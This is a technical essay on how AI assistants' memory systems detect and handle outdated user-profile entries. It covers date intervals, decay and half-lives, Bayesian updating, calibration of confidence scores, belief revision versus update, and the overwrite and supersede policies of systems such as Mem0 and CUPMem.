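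In the larger model's results, Zep was also the worst at describing how a preference had changed, scoring 50.5%, compared with 58.6% for the model with no history. *TransMem* suggests that a list of dated facts leaves the reader to work out which fact replaced which. Its system stores each change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. The system scored 62.3% on these questions, well above Zep but barely above ordinary search at 59.6%.

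*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases designed to be difficult. Graphiti did best on cases with time qualifiers, passing 24% of them. It passed 13% of the cases in which the user replaced a fact in different words. These scores may be too harsh, because the cases depend on details of wording that Graphiti loses when it rewrites messages as short facts.

### What happens without the dates?

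Su and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of a memory system with and without the use of dates. Their system, TSM, dates facts by when they happened and writes monthly summaries of the user. When asked a question, it works out which period the question concerns, discards summaries from other months, and ranks conversations higher if they contain facts from that period. In the comparison, they switched off this filtering and ranking and left the rest unchanged, again using LongMemEval.

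| Questions | Number | With dates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Reasoning about time | 133 | 69.9% | 63.9% |
| Facts that had changed | 78 | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| Several conversations combined | 133 | 69.2% | 71.4% |

Filtering by date helped with eight of the 133 questions about time, but with only one of the 78 about facts that had changed. This is probably because the filter needs a period to search, which "What did I do in July?" gives and "How should I get to work?" doesn't. The dates remained in the memory during the comparison, so the result measures their use in searching, not their value to a model that reads them.

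Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, tested how models use dates. They gave three models a single note about a user, the date of the note, and the current date. Each model could fill in a form that asked for current information or write "unknown". When the note was recent and stated a fact in the simple present, such as "works at Corvida", all three filled in the form. When the note gave an end date that had passed, all three wrote "unknown" instead of using the outdated fact.

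Notes that were eight months old and had no end date gave less consistent results.

| Model | Used "works at" notes | Used "is working at" notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 of 96 | 42 of 96 |

The first column shows that age is a crude signal. DeepSeek V4 Flash used every note of this kind when it was recent but rejected 67 of 96 when they were eight months old, although nothing else had changed. The facts were invented, so there is no right answer for how many were still true.

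A date doesn't record whether the user's wording suggested something temporary or settled. "I'm working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled one, even if both notes have the same date. Memory systems often remove this difference. In 210 of 381 pairs in the main test, the models writing the notes changed "is working" to "works" but left the matching simple-present statement alone, and the reverse never happened. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words beside the date.

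These reading tests were mostly exploratory, and the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for GPT-5.6 Luna. The results also depended heavily on the format. In another task, which did not show the date of the note or offer "unknown" as an answer, models used 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed, so storing the end dates was little help there.

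### Where dates stop helping

Dates resolve staleness well when an entry describes a plan with a known end or a fact that the user later explicitly replaces. Hanna's liking for blunt feedback is neither. The system recorded it on 21 April, but she never said when it began and probably won't announce when it ends. The entry's start date is therefore only the date it was recorded, and its end date stays open.

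A missing end date can mean that a fact still holds or only that nobody has reported a change. Databases store both cases as the same empty field, so readers can mistake the second for the first. When Panthi and colleagues displayed Graphiti's empty field as "valid until: not set", all three models became more confident that facts written as "is working" still held. Omitting the field would have been better.

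A "last confirmed" date is less misleading, but it only shows how long ago the user last confirmed the entry. If Hanna hasn't asked for harsh criticism in four months, that is good evidence of a change if she asked for feedback every week, but no evidence if she didn't ask for feedback at all. The date is the same in both cases, so the system would also need to know how often she had a reason to mention the preference.

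Sorting by date fails in a different way when an event makes an entry false without mentioning it. Chao and colleagues use the example of a broken leg. Suppose Hanna breaks hers on 20 September, before she has mentioned a train. Her latest statement about commuting is still that she cycles. The injury has a different predicate, so under *TOKI*'s definition the two facts don't contradict each other, however accurate their dates are. Using the newest of several conflicting entries doesn't help either, because the system has found no conflict. Zep's intervals did not solve this problem in *STALE*, where Zep did no better than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system.

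If a model does make the connection, the system can use the dates to close the cycling entry on 20 September. But a broken leg usually only interrupts a habit. If Hanna starts cycling to work again in December, the system needs a second interval for the same fact, and it can't open that interval until she gives some sign that she is riding again.

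## How sure should a system be of an old entry?

Unlike an entry about a trip in July, an entry saying that Hanna likes blunt feedback has no end date, so a system can only estimate the probability that it is true today. That probability depends on how likely the entry was to be right when the system wrote it, and on how likely Hanna is to have changed since. Designers usually handle the first part of this probability with a confidence score and the second with decay, which lowers an entry's weight as it ages.

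### From a rate of change to a probability

Suppose the chance that an entry stops being true is the same every day, no matter how long it has already held. Call this rate $\lambda$, measured per year, and let $P(t)$ be the probability that the entry is true $t$ years after Hanna last confirmed it. To be true a moment later, the entry must be true now and survive that moment, so

$$P(t+dt)=P(t)\,(1-\lambda\,dt)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{dP}{dt}=-\lambda P\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(t)=P(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

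Here $P(0)$ is the probability that the entry was true at the start. The half-life $h$ is the time in which the probability halves:

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},\qquad P(t)=P(0)\cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

The table applies this to three of Hanna's entries on 7 October 2026, with $P(0)=1$. The half-lives are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long such entries last.

| Entry | Days since last confirmed | Assumed half-life | Rate per year | Probability today | Probability if every half-life were 2 years |
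|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | 338 | 50 years | 0.014 | 99% | 73% |
| Cycles to work | 126 | 2 years | 0.35 | 89% | 89% |
| Training for a marathon | 212 | 4 months | 2.1 | 30% | 82% |

The last column shows the result of using one rate for every entry. The marathon training would get a higher confidence than the peanut allergy, only because Hanna mentioned the allergy first.

The 17.5% from the human ratings that Li and colleagues collected is a rate for events, not for any single preference, so it shouldn't be used as the fortnightly rate at which a preference changes. Used that way, it would give a half-life of seven weeks, and the chance that Hanna still likes blunt feedback would be down to 10% by now.

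A constant rate is only an approximation. Marathon training is much more likely to end just after the race than in the middle of the plan. Habits tend to become less likely to end the longer they have lasted. Suppose half of all new cyclists have a half-life of six months and the other half ten years. After two years, 6% of the first group and 87% of the second still cycle, so 93% of the remaining cyclists are from the second group. Someone still cycling after two years is therefore more likely to continue than a beginner, even though no individual's rate of quitting has changed.

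*FadeMem* has a formula that can produce both shapes. It replaces $e^{-\lambda t}$ with $e^{-\lambda t^{\beta}}$, where $\beta$ is 1.2 for short-term entries and 0.8 for long-term ones. The rate of loss rises with age when $\beta$ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. The designers chose these values to resemble human memory and did not base them on data about how long facts stay true.

### What one ambiguous remark is worth

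Suppose Hanna now asks for a podcast for the train tomorrow. She may have given up cycling, or she may be visiting her parents. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that she still cycles to work. With $H$ for "she still cycles" and $r$ for the remark,

$$\frac{P(H\mid r)}{P(\text{not }H\mid r)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(r\mid H)}{P(r\mid\text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from decay. At 89%, the odds are about 7.9 to 1. For the second, we can assume, again for illustration, that she would make such a remark in 5% of weeks if she still cycled and in 30% if she had switched to the train. The remark divides the odds by six, which leaves 1.3 to 1, or 57%. The system should no longer plan a cycle route automatically, but the entry is still more likely true than false.

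The answer depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If Hanna often takes trains at weekends and would make the remark in 15% of weeks anyway, the probability falls only to 80%. A system has to guess such numbers, so its result is unlikely to be accurate to the nearest percent. The calculation still shows that the system's earlier confidence in an entry should matter. A remark that divides the odds by six lowers the probability of the commute to 57%, but if a request for a satay recipe were equally strong evidence against the peanut allergy, it would lower that probability only from 99% to 93%.

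The user's wording also affects how strong the evidence is. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps "lives in Istanbul" when the user says "thinking about moving to London", but marks it as superseded when the user says "moved to London". This is a coarse version of Bayes' rule with two settings, one for weak evidence and one for strong.

A system can also apply Bayes' rule to silence, which is evidence only if Hanna would normally have mentioned the subject. Suppose she mentions her bike about once every two months while she cycles and never after she stops. Four months without a mention would then lower the probability that she still cycles from 89% to about 70%.

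### Forgetting curves

Most systems with decay don't estimate a probability of this kind. They borrow a formula for how people forget. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, introduced an early version for a companion chatbot called SiliconFriend. It follows the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is the share of a memory that remains, $t$ is the time since the last recall, and $S$ is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Whenever the chatbot recalls an item in a conversation, $S$ rises by 1 and $t$ returns to 0. If $t$ is in days, an item that has never been recalled has a half-life of about 17 hours, and one recalled four times has a half-life of three and a half days.

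Zhong and colleagues wanted a companion to seem more natural by forgetting unimportant things. They call their model of forgetting exploratory and highly simplified, and they did not propose it as a way to find stale entries. Their main test of recall used ten days of simulated conversations, which is too short for many facts about a person to change.

The formula has the same mathematical shape as the decay in Hanna's table, so the two are easy to confuse. But we can't infer how long Hanna will have her allergy from how quickly someone would forget it.

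Later systems have added more inputs. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) groups forgetting methods by whether they use an entry's age, how often the system retrieves it, or how important it seems. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), an entry's strength $S$ grows with the number of retrievals and confirmations, the entry's importance and its emotional weight. Of these, confirmations are the most relevant to whether the entry is true.

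A language model can also judge how quickly each entry goes out of date. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that infers statements about people from what they do on their computers. A model then gives each statement a decay score from 1 to 10, so that "User is eating ice cream" fades faster than a statement that the user is a PhD student. This should put Hanna's allergy and her marathon in the right order, but a score of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular number of days.

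Mullick and Tüzün instead sort facts into eleven categories, each with its own half-life, from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity. Preferences and habits have a half-life of 6 days. The system uses the decay only to rank entries for retrieval, together with their relevance to the question and other factors, so an old entry can still come first if nothing more recent is as relevant. The decayed values would be absurd as probabilities, since even with the longest half-life, Hanna's allergy would have a probability of less than one in 200,000 after 338 days.

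To test whether the categories helped, Mullick and Tüzün replaced them with general rules that treated all facts alike. The share of correct answers fell by only 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −6.0 to +2.7), but confabulation, in which the answering model makes something up, doubled from 12.0% to 24.2% of questions. So the categories seem to help mainly by preventing invented answers. For ten of the eleven categories, making decay up to four times faster or slower hardly affected which entries the system retrieved. The system is therefore robust to changes in the half-lives, but the test gives almost no support for the particular values chosen.

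### Does old evidence lose its value?

Recommender systems provide the best-known objection to decay. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) studied more than 100 million date-stamped film ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. He gave older ratings exponentially less weight, testing several rates of decay. Predictions improved as he slowed the decay and were best with none. Each user's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so old ratings had helped to predict newer ones.

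Koren's explanation is that people do change their tastes, but much of the old taste persists. With few ratings per person, discounting the old ones removes more signal than noise. He therefore kept all the ratings and modelled how people changed. For example, he described how generously user $u$ rates films on day $t$ as

$$b_u(t)=b_u+\alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t)+b_{u,t}$$

where $b_u$ is the user's lasting level, $\alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t)$ is a gradual drift, and $b_{u,t}$ applies to a single day. In a simple model without individual film tastes, allowing for drift reduced the typical error from 0.977 to 0.973 stars. Adding the single-day term reduced it to 0.961, about three times as large an improvement. Koren suggests that the daily effects could reflect a user's mood, the influence of ratings made on the same day, or another member of the household using the account.

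This is a problem for a system that writes a profile entry after one conversation, because it may mistake a one-day preference for a lasting one.

The objection to decay is weaker for some kinds of entry than for others. Hanna's former address is useless for choosing a restaurant tonight, but her old opinions of restaurants probably still help. Part of the benefit in Koren's data also came from patterns across users, such as which films the same people like, and those patterns are no use in a written profile of one person.

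Koren's own work also supports using different rates. His second model predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of other films. The influence of each of those ratings fades as $e^{-\beta_u\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between the two ratings and $\beta_u$ is a rate learned separately for each user. Together with his other adjustments for time, this reduced the error from 0.900 to 0.889. He still gave old and new ratings equal weight when training the model. An old rating is still equally good evidence of what the user liked then, even if it is weaker evidence of what they like now.

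Learning a rate for each entry is harder. *CAMeR* (2026) trained a small neural network to set a separate decay rate for each memory, but the network did not beat a fixed rule that multiplies every weight by 0.99 at each step. This is only weak evidence against varying the rates. The network's inputs were a memory's current weight, how often the system had used it and how recently, so it could not distinguish a memory about an allergy from one about a holiday. Its output also had to lie between 0.80 and 0.99, so it could make memories fade faster than the fixed rule but never slower.

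### Doubting an entry without deleting it

When an entry is unlikely to still be true, a system can word it more cautiously, rank it lower in searches, move it to an archive or delete it. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* sorts memories into stages by their retention. A memory is "active" while its retention is above 0.8, passes through "warm" and "cold" as retention falls, enters the "archive" at 0.2 and counts as "forgotten" at 0.05.

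Whether to use an entry also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the entry is true, $L$ the cost of ignoring it if it is true, and $c$ the cost of following it if it is false. Following the entry is better when

$$pL>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

If giving Hanna peanuts would be a thousand times as bad as needlessly leaving them out of a recipe, the system should keep avoiding them as long as the entry has more than a 0.1% chance of still being true. The "forgotten" threshold of 5% would be far too high for this entry. With a mild preference for Thai food, both mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%.

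This is also a reason to keep importance separate from decay. In *FadeMem*, the decay rate falls as an entry becomes more important:

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_{\text{base}}\,e^{-\mu I_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of entry $i$ and $\mu$ sets the strength of the effect. That protects the allergy, but it would also protect an important entry that changes often, such as who is looking after Hanna's child this month. Importance belongs in $L$, because it affects how much a mistake matters and not how long a fact stays true.

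In a list of entries, the system can store a probability beside each one. The prose profile that ChatGPT now keeps, as The Decoder describes it, has no obvious place for such a number, so the wording has to express any doubt. For example, "Hanna was cycling to work in June" stays true whatever she does in October and leaves open whether she still cycles, unlike "Hanna cycles to work."

### Stated, inferred or invented

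The kind of fact determines how fast the probability falls, but provenance, the record of where the entry came from, helps indicate where it should start. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory, which the system extracts from what a user wrote, from inference, a conclusion the user never stated. Hanna's peanut allergy is a memory in this sense, and her general liking for blunt feedback is an inference.

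Assume, for illustration, that such an inference has a 60% chance of being right, and that preferences of this kind have a half-life of three years. After 169 days, the probability is

$$0.6\times 2^{-169/1095}\approx 0.54$$

Nearly all the doubt about the entry already existed on the day it was written. A system that initially assigned it 100% confidence would still assign it 90%, and no reasonable decay rate would correct the initial error.

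What a user states isn't always more reliable than what the system infers. If Hanna writes "I'm never running again" after a hard training session, the system could quote her accurately and still be wrong about her a few days later. Most entries that Dash and colleagues examined restated what users had written, and some of those described temporary states.

A system can also have the language model rate its confidence in an entry. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reproduces notes ChatGPT kept in 2025 under the heading "assumed user preferences". One records that the user prefers structured formats such as XML and JSON, and ends with "Confidence=high". It isn't clear whether this rating means that the user often asked for such formats or that the preference is likely to last.

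Such labels work as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the entries marked 80% turn out to be true. A model's raw scores seldom are. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* rejects the probabilities a model assigns to its own words because they are often too high, and asks the model for a separate score instead. *Conf-Profile* (2025), which infers attributes such as age and occupation, found its raw scores so unevenly distributed that they needed adjusting before a program could apply thresholds to them.

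In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether models can identify which of their claims about a user are guesses. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six tasks, including writing a dating profile and choosing a birthday gift. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims in their answers by how well the three facts supported them.

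Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims rested on stereotypes or had no basis. By task, the rate ranged from 27% for the gift to 58% for describing the user's home. Someone who asks "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" is inviting the model to guess, so these rates overstate how often models would guess in ordinary profile writing. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. Guesses are more dangerous if a system later reads the answer and saves them as entries.

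Each model also checked its own answers for unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B flagged the lowest share, 13.0%, but the judge found the highest share in its answers, 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer unsupported claims tended to make more, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so this relationship may not exist. But the results give no evidence that models that flag fewer unsupported claims also make fewer.

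Self-checks were more informative when comparing answers from the same model. Sun and colleagues took pairs of answers, one with an above-average rate of unsupported claims and one without, and found that the model's own check identified the worse answer 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that self-checks can help a system filter its claims. But they compared whole answers, and the tasks differed greatly in how much guessing they required. A model could do fairly well just by recognizing that describing a home takes more guesswork than choosing a gift, which wouldn't help it decide which of two entries about Hanna to trust.

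In a small pilot, the models also kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them per round. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and still had it in the profile after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7.

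Sun and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the growth. The pilot had only two users, and its prompt told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. A prompt that let the models remove entries freely might have produced shorter profiles. The example about city life is harder to excuse, since the new message was good evidence against the entry. But the contradiction was implicit, so a literal reading of the prompt could require keeping the entry.

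They recommend tagging each entry as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. A system could use the tags to set different starting probabilities. They did not test whether this improves its answers.

### Keeping several conclusions at once

A tag still leaves only one conclusion in the profile. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store several candidates for the same attribute, each with its own score. For Hanna's feedback, these might be "likes it blunt" and "likes it blunt on job applications". A language model rates how strongly each new observation supports a candidate, and a new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When more support arrives with strength $\Delta$, the score $p$ becomes

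$$p_{\text{new}}=\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

This is the noisy-OR rule, which treats a candidate as false only if every piece of supporting evidence is misleading. It multiplies the chances that each piece is misleading, as if they were independent. Starting from 0.7, three more observations with a strength of 0.7 take the score to 0.91, 0.97 and then the maximum of 0.99. If an observation supports a different candidate, the score drops to 0.25, and the system keeps the earlier version as history.

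Decay affects only the search ranking. An entry that has had no new evidence for a long time becomes harder to retrieve, but its score stays the same. This keeps old evidence available, as Koren would want. However, the score never reflects the chance that the user has changed, so the entry about Hanna's cycling could stay at 0.99 for ten years without new evidence.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and scored each answer by how closely its words matched the correct one. Using GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 42.4, compared with 35.2 for Mem0 when they ran it and 41.0 in Mem0's published results. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the system completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing system.

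To measure what the alternatives contributed, they removed all but the most likely candidate, and the LoCoMo score fell to 22.6. When they kept all the candidates but hid their scores from the model, the LoCoMo score fell to 28.5. Both drops are large, but the first overstates the benefit of keeping alternatives. Mem0 also stores single conclusions and scores far higher than 22.6, so something else must also have weakened the reduced version.

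In another test, closer to the problem of a wrong entry, the researchers planted 102 wrong conclusions in the memory for the household game, then supplied a random mix of correct and misleading observations. The correct conclusion came to outrank the wrong one nearly twice as often as it did with a memory that stored only one conclusion.

Decay made little difference in the household game. The system completed 59.8% of tasks with no decay and 60.6% with the decay factor set to 1. These two settings should be equivalent, so differences of this size are probably noise.

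Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. For example, one conflicting observation drops a candidate's score to 0.25, whether ten remarks support it or only one. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate with ten supporting remarks would keep most of its lead.

### When repetition is not evidence

The noisy-OR rule assumes that each observation is independent, and it is only as reliable as that assumption. If Hanna asks for harsh criticism of a cover letter in April, a report in June and a speech in September, her requests are three reasonably separate pieces of evidence, but three requests about versions of the same cover letter on one afternoon are closer to a single piece.

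The worst case is evidence that the system produced itself. Suppose the assistant reads "likes blunt feedback" in the profile and writes "Since you like blunt feedback, I'll be direct". If the system later extracts profile entries from that conversation, it will find the same preference again. The assistant was relying on the entry, so it would have written this sentence whether or not the entry was true. The two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are therefore equal, and the probability that the entry is true shouldn't change, however often this happens.

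Hanna's reactions are weaker evidence than they seem, because she might accept 90% of blunt reviews if she likes them and 80% if she merely puts up with them. The table starts from the 54% calculated earlier and compares different kinds of evidence, again with illustrative numbers. It assumes that she would make an unprompted request in 20% of conversations about her writing if she liked bluntness and in 4% if she didn't.

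| Evidence | Probability that she likes blunt feedback |
|---|---|
| None since April | 54% |
| The assistant repeats the entry ten times | 54% |
| She accepts ten blunt reviews, always for the same reason, such as politeness | 57% |
| She accepts ten blunt reviews, each for an independent reason | 79% |
| She asks for harsh criticism once, unprompted | 85% |

One unprompted request is stronger evidence for an entry than ten accepted reviews, even if we generously assume the ten are independent. But a system that applied the noisy-OR rule with a strength of 0.7 to each accepted review would reach its maximum confidence of 0.99 after only four.

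The entry also prevents the system from collecting evidence against it. Liao and colleagues call this "self-reinforcing error" and give the example of a program that concludes from a few timeouts that an online service has failed. It stops using the service, so it can't detect when the service works again. Similarly, an assistant that always gives Hanna blunt reviews gets no evidence of how she would respond to a gentle one.

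Counting retrievals makes this worse. In MemoryBank, an entry becomes stronger every time the chatbot recalls it, so an entry that affects many answers lasts longer whether or not it is true. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* counts confirmations separately, which is better, but still adds strength for retrievals. To estimate whether an entry is true, a system should count only what the user says or does, and note whether the assistant raised the subject first. For the entry of 21 April, the system would count one request about one cover letter, no matter how many blunt reviews Hanna has received since.

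## Should new evidence replace an old entry or stand beside it?

Once a system has good evidence against an entry, the right edit depends on why the entry is wrong. Suppose Hanna writes "I don't cycle to work." She may have stopped when she started her new job, or the entry may never have been true, because the commute she asked about in February was only a ride to the station.

### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

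Belief-revision theory, a branch of logic about how to change a set of beliefs, separates these two cases. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, studied a believer who learns something new about a world that has stayed the same. If the new statement $p$ contradicts the beliefs $K$, the believer gives up just enough of $K$ to make room for $p$ and then adds it:

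$$K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

The $\div$ removes the belief that $p$ is false, and the $+$ adds $p$ with everything that follows from it. Logicians call the combined operation revision.

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that a change in the world needs a different operation from revision, called update. In one example, either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and somebody orders a robot to put the book on the floor. Revision would lead to the conclusion that the magazine is not on the floor, since only one of the two was there. But moving the book doesn't move the magazine, which may already have been on the floor. If somebody had only looked into the room and reported a book on the floor, the conclusion about the magazine would have been correct.

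Let $[K]$ be the situations that the old beliefs allow and $[p]$ the situations in which the new statement is true. Then

$$[K*p]=\min\nolimits_{K}[p],\qquad [K\diamond p]=\bigcup_{w\in[K]}\min\nolimits_{w}[p]$$

Revision ($*$) keeps the situations in $[p]$ that are closest to the old beliefs as a whole. Update ($\diamond$) takes each situation $w$ that might have been the real one, changes it as little as possible to make $p$ true, and keeps all the results. In the book example, revision leaves "book only", while update leaves "book only" and "both".

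The distinction affects more of Hanna's profile than the one entry.

| | She never cycled to work | She stopped on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the entry | Withdraw it for the whole period | End it on 1 September |
| How she commuted in May | Unknown | By bike |
| Entries inferred from it, such as "exercises daily" | Withdraw them unless they have other support | Keep them for the past and recheck them for the present |
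| Other entries inferred from similar questions | Trust them a little less | No reason to doubt them |

Neither theory determines which case applies. "I don't cycle to work" fits both, although adding "any more" would suggest a change and adding "actually" would suggest a correction. The source of the old entry can also help. If Hanna had said outright that she cycled to work, a change would be more likely, but an entry inferred from a question about lights may well have been wrong from the start.

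Both theories also require the believer to accept the new statement, which is a mistake if Hanna was joking. And they assume the believer recognises everything that follows from its beliefs, whereas language models often miss conflicts like the one between a broken leg and a cycling habit.

### Four policies for the same conflict

The entry of 21 April reads "Hanna likes blunt feedback". On 7 October, after the harsh review of her short story, Hanna writes "No more brutal honesty, please", and the system extracts "Hanna wants gentle feedback". The system could handle the conflict in four ways.

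| Policy | The profile afterwards |
|---|---|
| Overwrite | Only "wants gentle feedback" |
| Keep both and mark one superseded | "Wants gentle feedback" is active, and "likes blunt feedback" stays on record as superseded on 7 October |
| Split by condition | "Likes blunt feedback on job applications and gentle feedback on fiction" |
| Rebuild from transcripts | Whatever a model concludes after rereading the conversations about the cover letter and the story, along with all the others |

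If she has changed her mind about all feedback, the first two policies are right and the split is wrong, because she would keep getting harsh reviews of her cover letters. But the remark could also have been a joke from someone who enjoyed the review, a one-off request at the end of a bad day, or a friend's plea to his editor that she was quoting and the system misread as her own.

| Policy | If it was a joke | If it was a one-off | If it was a misreading |
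|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The profile loses a preference she still has | The same loss, for the sake of one evening | The same loss, because of something a friend said |
| Mark superseded | Her reviews become too gentle, but the system can restore the old entry | The same, and the history shows a lasting change that never happened | The same, and the history attributes the friend's wish to her |
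| Split | Only reviews of her fiction become too gentle | One evening becomes a permanent rule about fiction | A false rule about fiction, with job applications unaffected |
| Rebuild | The model may recognise the joke from the rest of the conversation | Later requests for harsh criticism can outweigh it | The same model will probably misread the same text again |

Overwriting an old entry and superseding it produce equally bad reviews the next day. They differ only once something leads the system to look again, because only superseding keeps the old entry available.

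Splitting the entry limits the damage, but the system may have invented the condition that separates the two halves. One cover letter and one short story differ in many ways, including length, deadline and how much Hanna cared about them. If she next asks for comments on a wedding speech, neither half of the entry clearly applies. A split is safer when she states the condition herself or when the pattern has appeared several times.

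Rebuilding the profile from the original chats has the best chance of recognizing that a user was joking, because the transcript preserves tone that an extracted entry loses. But it also means rewriting every other entry, so a model that rereads a year of chats to settle one question about feedback could leave out something unrelated, such as a peanut allergy.

Rebuilding from transcripts is still safer than repeatedly rewriting a summary. Suppose any given entry has a 99% chance of being kept in each rewrite. If the system rewrites its previous summary every week, only $0.99^{52}$, or about 59%, of the entries remain after a year. If it starts from the transcripts each time, every new profile contains about 99% of them, because an omission in one version doesn't carry over to the next. The system has to keep the transcripts, and it has to treat any correction Hanna made directly in the profile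 as evidence, or the next rebuild will undo that correction.

Marking the old entry as superseded seems the best default, since it uses few resources and the system can reverse it. In *DynamicMem*, systems that kept old and new statements apart did better on changed preferences than those that merged them, which supports this default. Overwriting is better when the user wants something removed. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to forget a former partner does not want the name kept as a superseded entry.

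### Mem0 stops overwriting

Mem0, one of the memory systems in the earlier comparisons, used to update and delete old entries but now only adds new ones. According to its notes for developers, it previously made two calls to a language model. The first extracted candidate facts from a conversation, and the second compared them with existing entries and chose to add, update or delete. Now a single call extracts the facts to be added. Mem0's *Highlights*, a list of its major releases, dates the change to 14 April 2026.

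Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting sometimes erased important information from the original fact, and deleting sometimes removed information that was useful later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, an assistant that keeps both facts can still understand a reference to the user's old neighbourhood.

Mem0 reports that its score on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts rose from 79.5% to 93.6%, or 11 more correct answers out of 78, after a release that adds new entries instead of overwriting old ones. But the release also changed how Mem0 searches its entries and added links between entries about the same person or place, so the improvement doesn't show that adding is better than overwriting.

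Mem0 did worse on BEAM, a test with histories of up to 10 million tokens. It scored 35.7% on resolving contradictions with 1 million tokens, its worst of ten categories at that length, and 32.5% with 10 million. The company gives no BEAM scores for the older version, so it is unclear how dropping updates and deletions affected these results.

The new version also stores facts from the assistant's own messages "with equal weight". This is useful when the assistant has booked a flight, for example, but it also lets the system store its own assumptions about Hanna as new facts.

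If a system only adds entries and never removes them, its search has to separate current information from outdated information. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide says that the search ranks current information higher. A later Mem0 article warns that a model may still average old and new entries or confidently choose the wrong one. To address this, Mem0 runs a background process called Dream, which retires outdated facts and merges duplicates, according to the *Dream* documentation. In its announcement, Mem0 says that outdated facts are "marked as superseded without losing history". According to the Mem0 settings page, this marking is always on for every customer. The current version therefore adds every new fact when it arrives and later marks the old facts it supersedes.

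A Mem0 plugin for a coding assistant uses crude rules for such a clean-up. When two entries conflict, its instructions treat the more recent one as the likely winner. The plugin also proposes deleting any entry that is more than 180 days old and not recently used, or that has fewer than five meaningful words. "Hanna is allergic to peanuts" is 338 days old and has about three meaningful words, so the plugin would propose deleting it unless somebody had pinned it, but would ask for confirmation before deleting it. *Memory consolidation*, from the database company Neo4j, describes a similarly cautious tool that only lists preferences that newer ones may have replaced, unless a developer tells it to apply the changes.

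### How CUPMem decides which entries to retire

The system can make these edits only if it detects that new evidence affects an old entry. CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside their *STALE* test, tries to do this when it stores the new evidence. It files each entry under one of 33 headings in 10 areas of life, such as "current commute mode" under routine and transport. Some headings, including this one, normally allow only one current value. Others allow several, so two preferences about feedback could both remain active.

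Suppose Hanna mentions on 20 September that she has broken her leg. CUPMem records the injury under health and looks for older entries that it might affect. It checks three groups:

$$\text{entries to check}=\text{direct}\cup\text{affected}\cup\text{global}$$

The direct group contains entries in the area the remark is about, here her health. For the affected group, a language model uses common sense to predict which other areas the news might change, such as transport and exercise. The global group is a small selection from the rest of the profile, in case the prediction missed something. The search should reach the cycling entry through the affected group.

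The model then gives each of these entries one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What CUPMem does | Example from Hanna's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves the entry active | Allergic to peanuts |
| Stale | Archives the entry | Is training for a marathon |
| Replace | Archives the entry and records a new value | Cycles to work, if she adds that her sister now drives her |
| Unknown | Stops using the old value without naming a new one | Cycles to work, if she doesn't say how she gets there now |

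"Unknown" is the most useful addition. A system that can only keep or replace an entry must either keep the one that says Hanna cycles to work or replace it with a guess. But CUPMem has no verdict for an entry that was never true, so it can do what Katsuno and Mendelzon call update but not what they call revision. If Hanna explained that she had only been joking about a peanut allergy, the system would have to archive the allergy as stale, as if she had recovered from it.

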